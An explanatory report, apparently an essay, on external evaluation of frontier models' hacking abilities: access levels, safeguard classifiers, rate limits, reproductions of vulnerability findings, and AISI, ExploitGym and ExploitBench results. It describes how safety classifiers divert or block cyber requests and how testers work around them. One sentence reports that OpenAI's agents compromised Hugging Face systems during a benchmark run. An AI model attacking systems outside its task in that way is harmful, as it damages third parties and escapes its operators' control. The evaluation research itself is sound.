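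OpenAI also makes its models refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A tester who sends hundreds of hacking tasks might end up in that group, and later attempts would then face stricter rules than earlier ones.

Fable 5 posed a different problem at its launch in June 2026. Its safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that look for potential misuse. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Fable 5 could solve 80% of a set of tasks and Opus 4.8 could solve 50%, and that the classifiers diverted 90% of the tasks. The tester would then record

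0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53%

and might conclude that Fable 5 was barely better than its predecessor. On a task with many steps, the switch could also happen partway through, so that the result belonged to neither model.

Anthropic told users whenever the classifiers switched a request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, so a tester could record the notices and exclude those attempts, but that might leave very little to analyze. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions, but this average covers all customers, most of whom weren't asking for exploits. In its own cyber tests, Anthropic had the classifiers block requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 made no progress. A tester using the public product would therefore measure either the classifiers or mostly Opus 4.8.

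Results like these help show what an ordinary customer can get the product to do. For claims about the underlying model, Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. But the exemptions were specific to each field. Glasswing members had the cyber safeguards lifted, while Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version that kept the cyber safeguards. Approval in one field therefore doesn't help someone check claims in the other.

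### Three levels of access

A tester may need more than a model with its safeguards turned off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) divides access into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Model access can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the replies, but they can still get much more than a customer does. This may include earlier checkpoints, the model's written reasoning, a version that hasn't learned to refuse, and the ability to turn classifiers off. Reading the reasoning helps testers tell a refusal from a real failure.

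Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it, which means training it further on the tester's own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Testers can also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. These reduce the need for repeated runs. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question with probability *p*, a tester who asks *n* times has a standard error of

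√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model gives a particular answer with probability *p* = 30%, a tester who estimates *p* from repeated tries has a standard error of about 14 percentage points after 10 tries and 5 after 100. A tester who can see the log-probabilities can read *p* directly. Log-probabilities help less with hacking, where success depends on a long chain of actions and on how the target responds.

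With white-box access, evaluators also get full access to the model's activations, which are its internal signals, and its gradients, which show how changing the model would change its output. Researchers have used methods that rely on this access to find harmful behavior in open-weight models that questioning alone missed. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying these methods on a closed model.

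The second dimension, information, covers training data, the deployed model's setup, and the lab's own tests and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine all three dimensions into access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

| Level | Model access | Main information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards | System prompt (the model's standing instructions), available tools, summary statements about the lab's tests, and details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
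| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Full test reports and transcripts, scaffold design, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the results.

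Evaluators have sometimes had less access than AL1. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most about a quarter of the time in the table. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build a suitable scaffold or rerun tests that went wrong. They tend to find only the obvious problems, so a reassuring result from a test this short should carry little weight.

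Charnock and colleagues believe labs could offer AL2 today. Labs have provided most of what it includes before, such as fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers details of their safeguards and known weaknesses. But they did so at different times and for different people, so it's less clear that any lab could provide everything at once just before a release.

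The levels are better suited to searching for hidden abilities than to rerunning a lab's tests. A rerun usually requires only black-box access and the lab's scaffold, but the levels include the scaffold's design only at AL3. A lab could therefore grant all the technical access in AL2 and still leave outsiders unable to repeat its best result. Charnock and colleagues allow labs to mix levels, so a lab could share the scaffold without exposing the model's internals.

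### What the EU Code and AEF-1 require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is the figure used in the table. For monitoring after release, it calls for access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are similar. They also read the Code as requiring the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results where these are relevant to the risk.

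That reading is reasonable, but as they acknowledge, a lab could easily disagree about what is "appropriate". Who counts as an external evaluator was also unsettled. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on June 12, asked experts what independence and qualifications such evaluators should have.

AEF-1 is a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, SecureBio and the research organization RAND, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation. It also recommends giving them, where relevant, system prompts, information about training, the lab's own results and known vulnerabilities, and letting them fine-tune the model if customers can.

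AEF-1 sets conditions for evaluations but can't force a lab to open its model. It may still have some influence, because an evaluator who follows it can refuse to present a rushed or restricted test as adequate. The European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions, which may also help evaluators negotiate.

### Rate limits, bans and disappearing models

Labs limit how much a customer can use a model in a given period, and Charnock and colleagues warn that these rate limits can prevent statistically significant results. To reject a claimed success rate of 1%, a tester needs 299 straight failures, which would use about 15 billion tokens at 50 million per attempt. Under a hypothetical limit of 2 million tokens per minute, the attempts would take more than five days running continuously, or about three-quarters of a one-week access period. Rejecting a rate of 0.1% would take 52 days.

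Labs' data-retention rules can also be a problem. Evaluators keep some test questions secret so that labs can't train on them, and *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests that labs guarantee not to log the institute's tests. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. It promises not to train on the data, but outsiders have to trust that promise. The policy also has a safety purpose, since it helps Anthropic detect attacks spread across many requests.

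Testers who work without a lab's invitation risk being banned or facing legal action, because testing whether a public model will help with a cyberattack looks a lot like trying to misuse it. Researchers have proposed a safe harbor, in which labs would agree not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith and handle dangerous findings responsibly. Many software companies make similar promises to people who report security flaws.

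Attackers might pose as researchers. Labs could reduce that risk by registering testers in advance or by having an independent body review disputed cases. A safe harbor would lower testers' risk of punishment, but it wouldn't turn off the classifiers, so someone trying to check a hacking claim still couldn't run the test.

Evaluators can also lose access to a model after its release. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, and already limits it to customers who had access before. Anthropic temporarily suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launch. When it launched Mythos 5, it offered the model to Glasswing members as an upgrade from Mythos Preview, describing the two as comparable in most cases. A comparable model is fine for someone who wants to fix software, but someone checking what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview in April needs Mythos Preview itself. Charnock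 and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep stable access to the same version after newer ones replace it.

### Why labs restrict access, and the replies

Labs say they restrict access mainly to prevent misuse. The skills that let a defender find and fix a flaw also let an attacker exploit it, and once a lab opens a model to everyone, it can't choose who benefits. Skeptics reply that secrecy also serves a lab's commercial interests. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a friend in cybersecurity who suspected the announcement was hype, partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model.

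The risk of misuse is a much stronger reason to vet testers than to exclude them. OpenAI already vets people for work that could be dangerous if misused, such as malware analysis and exploit development.

The way labs choose people may make it harder for skeptics to get access. OpenAI considers, among other factors, whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, and a skeptic who wants to check whether a claim is inflated may not look very useful by that measure.

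Labs also worry that access could expose their secrets. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and white-box access might help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators who work with several labs could also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that labs can keep the model on their own servers, give testers temporary accounts, log what they do and have them sign confidentiality agreements. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes limiting details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

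The worry about theft is strongest for grey-box and white-box access. A rerun usually needs only black-box access, so theft is a weaker reason to refuse one, although the scaffold may be a trade secret.

The last reason is staff time, because someone at the lab has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often while colleagues are preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard terms, such as those in AEF-1, and a single contact person would reduce the burden, but neither would remove the delay. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. Even an evaluator who got access on the day of the warning would have had slightly less than the Code's usual minimum of 20 business days, and the model could have changed during that time.

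## Reproducing published hacking results on public models

Reproducing a published result on a public model doesn't require the lab's permission, but the researcher has to know what code and tools the original model was given. A 2024 dispute about GPT-4 was about those details.

### The GPT-4 dispute

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang et al., 2024) reported that an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known software flaws, which included flaws in WordPress plugins, container software and Python packages. The agent could read the public description of each flaw, and it attacked a copy of the software in a sandbox. Nine other models in the same agent framework exploited none of the 15.

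GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%), but a flaw counted as exploited if any of five attempts worked. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time, so an outsider who tried each flaw once should have expected about six successes. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right weakness in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one (7%).

Rerunning all 75 GPT-4 attempts would have cost only about $264, at an average of $3.52 each, and anyone could pay to use GPT-4. But Fang and colleagues did not publish the prompt, the agent's 91 lines of code, or any record of what the agent did. They said OpenAI had asked them not to release the prompts publicly, and they offered to share them on request.

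Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, objected in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) that the agent could search the web, so GPT-4 might simply have looked up the attacks. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long and all linked from the official vulnerability database. Fang and colleagues had stressed that 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that the agent exploited nine of those. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have remembered those nine attacks, but it could still have found them by searching.

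Rohlf also gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without giving it web access. GPT-4 failed to exploit the flaw because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits include. This is weak evidence, since a full agent might have found the missing detail by probing the software.

The failure of the other nine models somewhat supports Fang and colleagues, because some of those models should have succeeded too if finding an exploit online had been enough. But GPT-4 may just have been better at using the tools, which would fit Rohlf's view that it was joining up existing pieces of code. The drop from 87% to 7% doesn't settle this, because an agent that doesn't know which flaw it is looking for doesn't know what to search for.

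Without the agent's logs or code, Rohlf could not check whether it had opened a page containing an exploit, or rerun it with web search turned off to see what it could do alone, so the question stayed open. The logs might also have explained why the paper reports that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the 11 flaws published after its training cutoff, since no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage.

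Journalists couldn't determine whether the paper's claims were true. The Stack, a technology news site, showed the paper to another security researcher, who saw "no real evidence" in it. The site also messaged the lead author, who didn't reply.

Later work avoided some of these problems. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Sean Heelan describes giving agents a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript, so there was no public exploit to find. He set six scenarios with different defenses and goals. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four, and between them they wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. Heelan published the code needed to repeat the experiment.

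### AISLE's test of single functions

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview gave outsiders new cases to try. Within two days, Stanislav Fort reported tests of small, cheap models on two of the bugs Anthropic had showcased, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws.

Fort copied out the function that contained each bug and asked each model, in a single prompt, to look for security problems. The models had no tools and couldn't run the code.

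All eight models flagged the FreeBSD bug, in which the server copies more data than the available space can hold. The cheapest model cost $0.11 per million tokens. However, Fort told the models that the data came from the network and that the sender controlled its stated length, which for this type of bug is close to telling them where to look.

The OpenBSD bug is subtler. It involves two mistakes that are harmless until a number becomes so large that it wraps around, which lets two checks pass that should never both pass. Only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole chain. Kimi K2 got most of it, and the other six models failed. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD bug as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

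The models had more help here too. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a security tester, quotes the OpenBSD prompt, in which the models were asked to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around, the central idea of the bug. Six of eight models still failed, which suggests that the bug is hard to find. GPT-OSS-120b's success is little evidence of whether it would have found the bug without the hint.

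Fort acknowledges that the models would do no better than this in a fully autonomous search, and probably worse. But he argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search to small pieces of code anyway. That is a reasonable defense of showing the models one function at a time, but it doesn't justify the hint. A scaffold built without knowledge of the bug would have to try many hints on every function, which would cost more and raise more false alarms.

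### What happened when the bug was fixed

After Fort published the results, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the FreeBSD function with the fix in place. The model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran the flawed and fixed versions three times each. These are the results for the six models with a full set of runs:

| Model | Flagged the flawed version | Cleared the fixed version |
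|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

Sensitivity is the share of flawed code that a tester flags, and specificity is the share of sound code that it clears. In this test the models had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 33%. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 flagged both the flawed and the fixed code, so their verdicts couldn't be used to tell one from the other. They had explained the real bug fairly well in the earlier test, so they weren't just guessing. But they also gave false reasons why the fixed code was unsafe, and someone who didn't know the answer would have had trouble telling these from the correct explanation.

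Low specificity does the most damage in a large search, because most code is sound. If a fraction *r* of functions contain a serious flaw, then the share of warnings that are real is

(sensitivity × *r*) / (sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*))

If one function in a thousand has such a flaw, then with the figures above a reviewer would have to read about 666 false alarms for each real bug. At a specificity of 99%, it would be about ten. The estimate of 666 is probably too high, because a fixed function looks almost identical to the flawed one and is harder to recognize as safe than ordinary code.

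A model that does well on one such test may do badly on another. Fort also tried a short program that seems to let an attacker tamper with a database but discards the attacker's input. GPT-OSS-120b, which had a perfect record on the FreeBSD function, wrongly called this program vulnerable, while GPT-OSS-20b got it right.

We can't compare these error rates with those of Mythos Preview. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, points out that Anthropic hasn't said how often the model flags sound code. For bugs that corrupt memory, Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects the illegal access when the program runs, and they had seen no false positives in FFmpeg. But this result describes the final reports, not what the model initially flagged. They also say that they can't check logic errors as reliably.

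### Vidoc's five projects

Vidoc Security had the models do more of the work. It used opencode, an open-source coding agent, to run GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on bugs that Anthropic had described and the projects had since fixed. Vidoc started each case with the file that contained the bug. The model split the file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk and could read other files in the project. Each model got three attempts per case.

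| Project | Type of flaw | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Too much data copied into a fixed space | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Botan | Certificate check that can accept a forgery | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | Logic error in network code | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | Error in video decoding | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL | Missing check on digital signatures | Partial | Partial |

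"Partial" means the attempts produced useful leads but didn't identify the bug. In the best wolfSSL attempt, for example, the model found a missing check in the right piece of code but misstated what the check was for. A developer who trusted that report could have fixed the wrong problem.

The OpenBSD result is the most impressive, because Vidoc says it used the same standard workflow throughout, apparently without a hint like AISLE's. But with only three attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%, so GPT-5.4 might well have found the OpenBSD bug with a few more tries.

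Vidoc reports that scanning a file always cost less than $30. If that applies to each attempt, the 30 attempts in the table cost less than $900 in total, which an academic group could easily afford. But the study measures only sensitivity, not specificity, because Vidoc doesn't report how many false alarms the agents raised and didn't test the fixed versions. The model had split the FreeBSD file into 42 chunks, which gave the agents many opportunities to report something that wasn't there.

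### How much the hints matter

Anthropic's original search was a much larger task than either reproduction:

| | Carlini and colleagues | Fort | Vidoc Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code shown | A whole project, with each attempt focused on a different file | One function known to be flawed | One file known to be flawed, in chunks, with access to other files |
| Hints | None about the bug | The function's role and, for OpenBSD, the kind of error | Line ranges that the model itself had chosen |
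| Tools | Running and debugging the program | None | A coding agent that could read the project's files |
| Attempts | About 1,000 on OpenBSD, and a scan of hundreds of FreeBSD files | One per model at first, then three on the FreeBSD function | Three per model and case |
| Working exploit | Yes, for FreeBSD | No | No |

The usual objection to the reproductions is that finding a vulnerability in a large codebase is much harder than recognizing one you are shown. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of AISLE's results, compared Fort's test to telling a needle from a single straw.

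Vidoc answers part of this objection in an appendix. One of its prompts told an agent to focus on 58 lines that contained the FreeBSD bug, but Vidoc explains that the model had chosen those lines itself when it planned how to divide the file. Agents examined every chunk, so one of them was bound to get the flawed function. This seems to be a good answer about the lines, but Vidoc still chose the file. The Botan prompt also named a second file that might help, and Vidoc doesn't say whether the model or a person picked it.

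*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the code-scanning vendor Semgrep, measured how much narrowing the search helps. It tested five public models on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD bugs, with eight attempts at each. Given the whole file and a simple request to find the vulnerability, no model gave a completely correct answer. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 named the right function and explained part of the problem in two of eight attempts. Given only that function, it explained that part every time. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD bug in all eight attempts with the whole file. With the function alone, it explained at least two of the bug's three parts every time, and all three once.

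Opus 4.6 succeeded on OpenBSD in all three of Vidoc's attempts but in none of Semgrep's eight. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the true success rate had been the same in both studies, all three successes would have been Vidoc's only once in 165 times. The difference more likely arose because Vidoc's scaffold made the model look at the file piece by piece.

Semgrep says its whole-file test followed Anthropic's method, but the test left out most of the repetition. Eight failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. The test is good evidence that a simple prompt on a long file works badly. It doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would miss these bugs in a search as large as Anthropic's.

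Other evidence suggests that finding a flaw without guidance used to be the hardest part. Menders describes a 2025 benchmark of 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The benchmark varies how much information the agent gets in advance. The best agent scored 5% at detecting flaws with up to three attempts. Models have improved a great deal since then, but testers can still use this approach to measure how much a hint helps.

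### Searching the whole kernel

Fort responded to the haystack objection with an experiment, described in *System Over Model*. A scanner feeds every file in a project to a cheap model, which writes a briefing on the file, looks for bugs, and then reviews its own findings several times. The model can search the project for text but can't run anything. The prompts concentrate on common memory errors, a category that includes the FreeBSD bug, but they are the same for every file.

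Fort first tested the scanner on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD bug. Three of the models had also been tested on the flawed and fixed functions alone, so we can compare their results directly. In that earlier test, they flagged the flawed version all nine times and cleared the fixed version five times. With the scanner and the whole file, they flagged the flawed version six times and cleared the fixed version eight times. The extra review made the models less likely to repeat the false alarm, but they also missed the real bug more often. "Cleared" means only that the scanner didn't report this particular bug, and it may have raised other false alarms about the file.

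Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which had about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of findings remained after the automatic review. Fort ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. Some were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one. Model fees for this scan, another of OpenBSD and all the benchmarks came to less than $100, not counting the time spent reviewing the findings.

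Compared with the single-function test, this is much better evidence that cheap models can find real bugs without someone pointing to them. It is less clear that they would have found the ones Anthropic found. Fort argues that the scanner treats each file separately, so if it detects the bug in one file, it would also detect it in a full scan. That is true of detection, but a person would still have to pick the bug out of hundreds of other findings, and Fort doesn't report where it would have ranked. Fort also doesn't claim that the scanner rediscovered the OpenBSD bug.

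Fort published the scanner, which allowed others to test it. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran it on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, Gemma and GPT-OSS-20b. In the first run with each model, the scanner failed to report the showcase bug. Gemma hallucinated a safety check in the code. GPT-OSS-20b found the bug, but its confidence in the finding fell during the review.

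clearbluejar then repeated the steps that had failed. Gemma found the bug in all 17 further attempts, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14 further reviews. Someone who had stopped after the first runs would have wrongly concluded that neither model could do it.

The scanner still produced false alarms. In the first Gemma run, it reported 30 vulnerabilities. clearbluejar checked each against the source code and found one real defect, which wasn't the showcase bug. An extra step that asked the model whether an attacker could reach each flaw cut the list from 30 to five. In a separate test, the same step kept the showcase bug five times out of five. All the work, including false starts, cost about $12 in model fees. Rohlf couldn't make this kind of check in 2024.

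None of these studies ran a strong public model through a search as broad as Anthropic's, although such a search looks affordable. One pass of Vidoc's method over 500 likely files in the FreeBSD kernel would cost at most $15,000 at $30 per file, somewhat less than the upper limit Anthropic gave for its OpenBSD search. A fair reproduction would have to use code from before the fix, turn off web access, and report every false alarm.

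### Commercial interests and the press

AISLE and Vidoc both had something to gain from these results. AISLE sells a system that works with many different models, and Fort's main argument is that the system matters more than the model. Vidoc's write-up ends by recommending its own product. Semgrep's results also suited its business, since it concluded that models do better when conventional software first picks out suspicious code. Anthropic also has an interest in people believing that its model is exceptional.

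These interests justify checking the results, but not dismissing them. Fort published the scanner and the full transcripts, and Semgrep published its benchmark. Skeptics can read the models' answers or rerun the tests, which nobody outside the project could do with the GPT-4 agent.

Some of the coverage claimed more than the studies had shown. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, is much stronger than the article itself, which notes that the studies don't dispute Mythos Preview's overall performance. Schneier and Lie wrote that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples, but Fort's first study covered only two. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that Schneier apparently advises AISLE, which his essay with Lie doesn't mention.

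Fort's own claims also became stronger. In April, Fort wrote that Mythos Preview was almost certainly very capable and that Anthropic had exaggerated only how exclusive its abilities were. In a later online reply, Fort argued that Mythos was not significantly better at finding unknown flaws than cheaper models with specialized training and a good scaffold. But that argument compares a purpose-built system with a general model, so it doesn't show how good Mythos would be in the same system.

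### Building the attack

The studies are weakest on exploits. Fort told the models which of FreeBSD's defenses were missing and asked how someone might attack the flaw. All of the models gave plausible outlines but had no way to test them. Fort then pointed out that the attack was too large for the available space. None of the models proposed Mythos Preview's solution, which was to split the attack across several requests. Some suggested alternatives, which Fort didn't test.

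AISLE later said that it wasn't claiming to match Mythos at writing exploits. But *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic's main concern was that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into exploits and combine the pieces into complete attacks. The reproductions therefore weaken the idea that only Mythos Preview can find such bugs, but they hardly address Anthropic's main stated reason for restricting it.

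Heelan's experiment is more relevant here because the agents built working exploits. Carlini and colleagues had written that Opus 4.6 generally succeeded close to 0% of the time at developing exploits on its own. Heelan's agents solved four of six scenarios with Opus 4.5, an older model. Both results can be true, because Heelan gave the agents the flaw and chose a target much smaller than a browser or an operating system. But they suggest that the near-0% rate reflects Anthropic's tests and scaffold as much as the model.

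## Independent cyber tests by outsiders given access

AISI had access to Mythos Preview, unlike the people who tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings on public models. Two academic projects on exploit development also obtained results from the model. These tests are the best outside evidence on whether it can carry out attacks as well as find flaws, although Anthropic controlled access and ran some of the tests itself.

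### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the two easier levels and 50 million at the two harder ones, and averaged five attempts. Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025.

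Each of these tasks tests one skill, while a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, would take a human expert 20 hours. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

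Mythos Preview didn't complete the second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack the industrial ones.

Neither range had active defenders or penalized the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

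AISI later received a newer checkpoint and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The table shows how many of ten attempts each model completed.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |

AISI describes the newer checkpoint's results as stronger. But on The Last Ones, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, as Fisher's exact test shows. Suppose the two checkpoints are equally good, so that the nine successes could have fallen anywhere among the 20 attempts. The probability that exactly *k* of them fell among the earlier checkpoint's ten is

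P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × C(10, 9 − *k*) / C(20, 9)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Adding up the cases from *k* = 0 to *k* = 3 gives

(10 + 450 + 5,400 + 25,200) / 167,960 ≈ 0.185

If the two checkpoints were equally good, an equally large gap in the other direction would be just as likely, so they would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time (two-sided *p* ≈ 0.37).

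The same test gives a *p*-value of 0.21 for Cooling Tower. The newer checkpoint did better on both ranges, so the combined evidence is stronger, with a *p*-value of about 0.07. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but 40 attempts aren't enough to be sure.

AISI would need about 42 attempts with each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85. At that price, the 84 attempts would cost about $7,100.

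### Two checkpoints with one name

People who argued about Mythos Preview in spring 2026 were sometimes talking about different versions of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early tests, including AISI's first, used an early internal checkpoint. Project Glasswing members received a stronger version on April 7.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released, completed The Last Ones as often as the early checkpoint did. Based on AISI's first report, a reader could reasonably conclude that a released model had caught up with the one Anthropic was withholding, but the second report gave reason to disagree. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks people used to compare them, which made the disagreement harder to resolve.

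The same confusion could do more harm when a test result is reassuring. If an evaluator finds that an early checkpoint can't do something dangerous, and the lab then releases a stronger one under the same name, readers may assume that the evaluator cleared the released model.

The ranges don't prove that the April version was better than GPT-5.5 either. The comparison is again six successes against three, with a *p*-value of 0.37. The evidence for a real gap comes mainly from tests of exploit development.

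### ExploitGym and ExploitBench

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues) and *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured whether models could turn known flaws they were given into working attacks. Both include flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

| | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 898: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel | 41 in V8 |
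| What the model receives | A description of the flaw and an input that triggers it | A description of the flaw and the code that fixed it |
| Standard defenses | Off in the main test | On |
| Limit | Two hours, one attempt | 300 turns |
| Scoring | Success or failure | 16 steps, ending with running the attacker's code |
| Mythos Preview | 157 successes | Reached the last step on 18 flaws |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 successes | Reached the last step on one flaw, using OpenAI's own scaffold |

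On ExploitGym, the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on what counts as success. For a controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues required models to use the flaw they had been given, but models often broke in through a different one. If those cases count too, the lead is only 226 to 210. When Wang and colleagues turned standard defenses back on and retried the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview still solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, both with and without the defenses.

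The academics designed ExploitGym, but their co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, who arranged access to the models and helped run some of the experiments. Anthropic ran the attempts with Mythos Preview, which received an extra file of instructions. For most models, two AI judges checked whether each exploit used the intended flaw, and people settled disagreements, but Claude was the only judge for Mythos Preview.

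In a check against human experts on 58 exploits, the Claude judge made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that used another flaw. It therefore let through about 7% of the 28 exploits that should have failed. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, far too few to explain its lead.

Wang and colleagues tested the models with the labs' usual safeguards off. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and the filters blocked 88% of attempts before the model used any tools. A team without special access therefore can't repeat GPT-5.5's result, even though the model is commercially available.

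A team with access would also have to pay for the runs, which averaged $34.55 per task for GPT-5.5, or about $31,000 for all 898 tasks. The open-weight model GLM-5.1 cost about $5,700 but solved only four tasks. The team would also have to isolate its computers carefully, since OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face while running this benchmark.

The two-hour limit probably lowered Mythos Preview's score. In a longer test, it solved 204 tasks within six hours, while Opus 4.6 leveled off at about 15 after half an hour. Lee and Brumley also object that a time limit penalizes models whose provider is slow that day. They count turns instead, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. Counting turns is fairer to those models, although a model can still use far more tokens per turn than others.

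ExploitBench is smaller, but it provides clearer evidence of a gap between Mythos Preview and public models. Lee and Brumley ran all the models with the same basic scaffold and left V8's defenses on for Mythos Preview. With that scaffold, Mythos Preview took full control on 18 of the 41 flaws, and none of the eight public models did so on any. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it supports Anthropic's claim that the model was a leap forward in exploit development.

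Outsiders can inspect much of ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley published the code, the test environments and the transcripts of the public models. They also fixed the versions of all supporting software, so anyone who rebuilds a test later should get the same target. Programs check each step, so nobody has to trust an AI judge. An outsider can therefore look for loopholes in the grading and, with suitable access, rerun the public models.

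The 18 successes are harder to check because Lee and Brumley had access to Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement with Anthropic, and the transcripts they published don't include it. Readers have to rely on Lee's judgment. According to The Decoder, Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser flaws, read the Mythos Preview transcripts one by one and compared the model to a fairly competent browser security researcher.

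### Why Astra scored 100% and 39%

Less than four months after Lee and Brumley's paper, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a private version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version.

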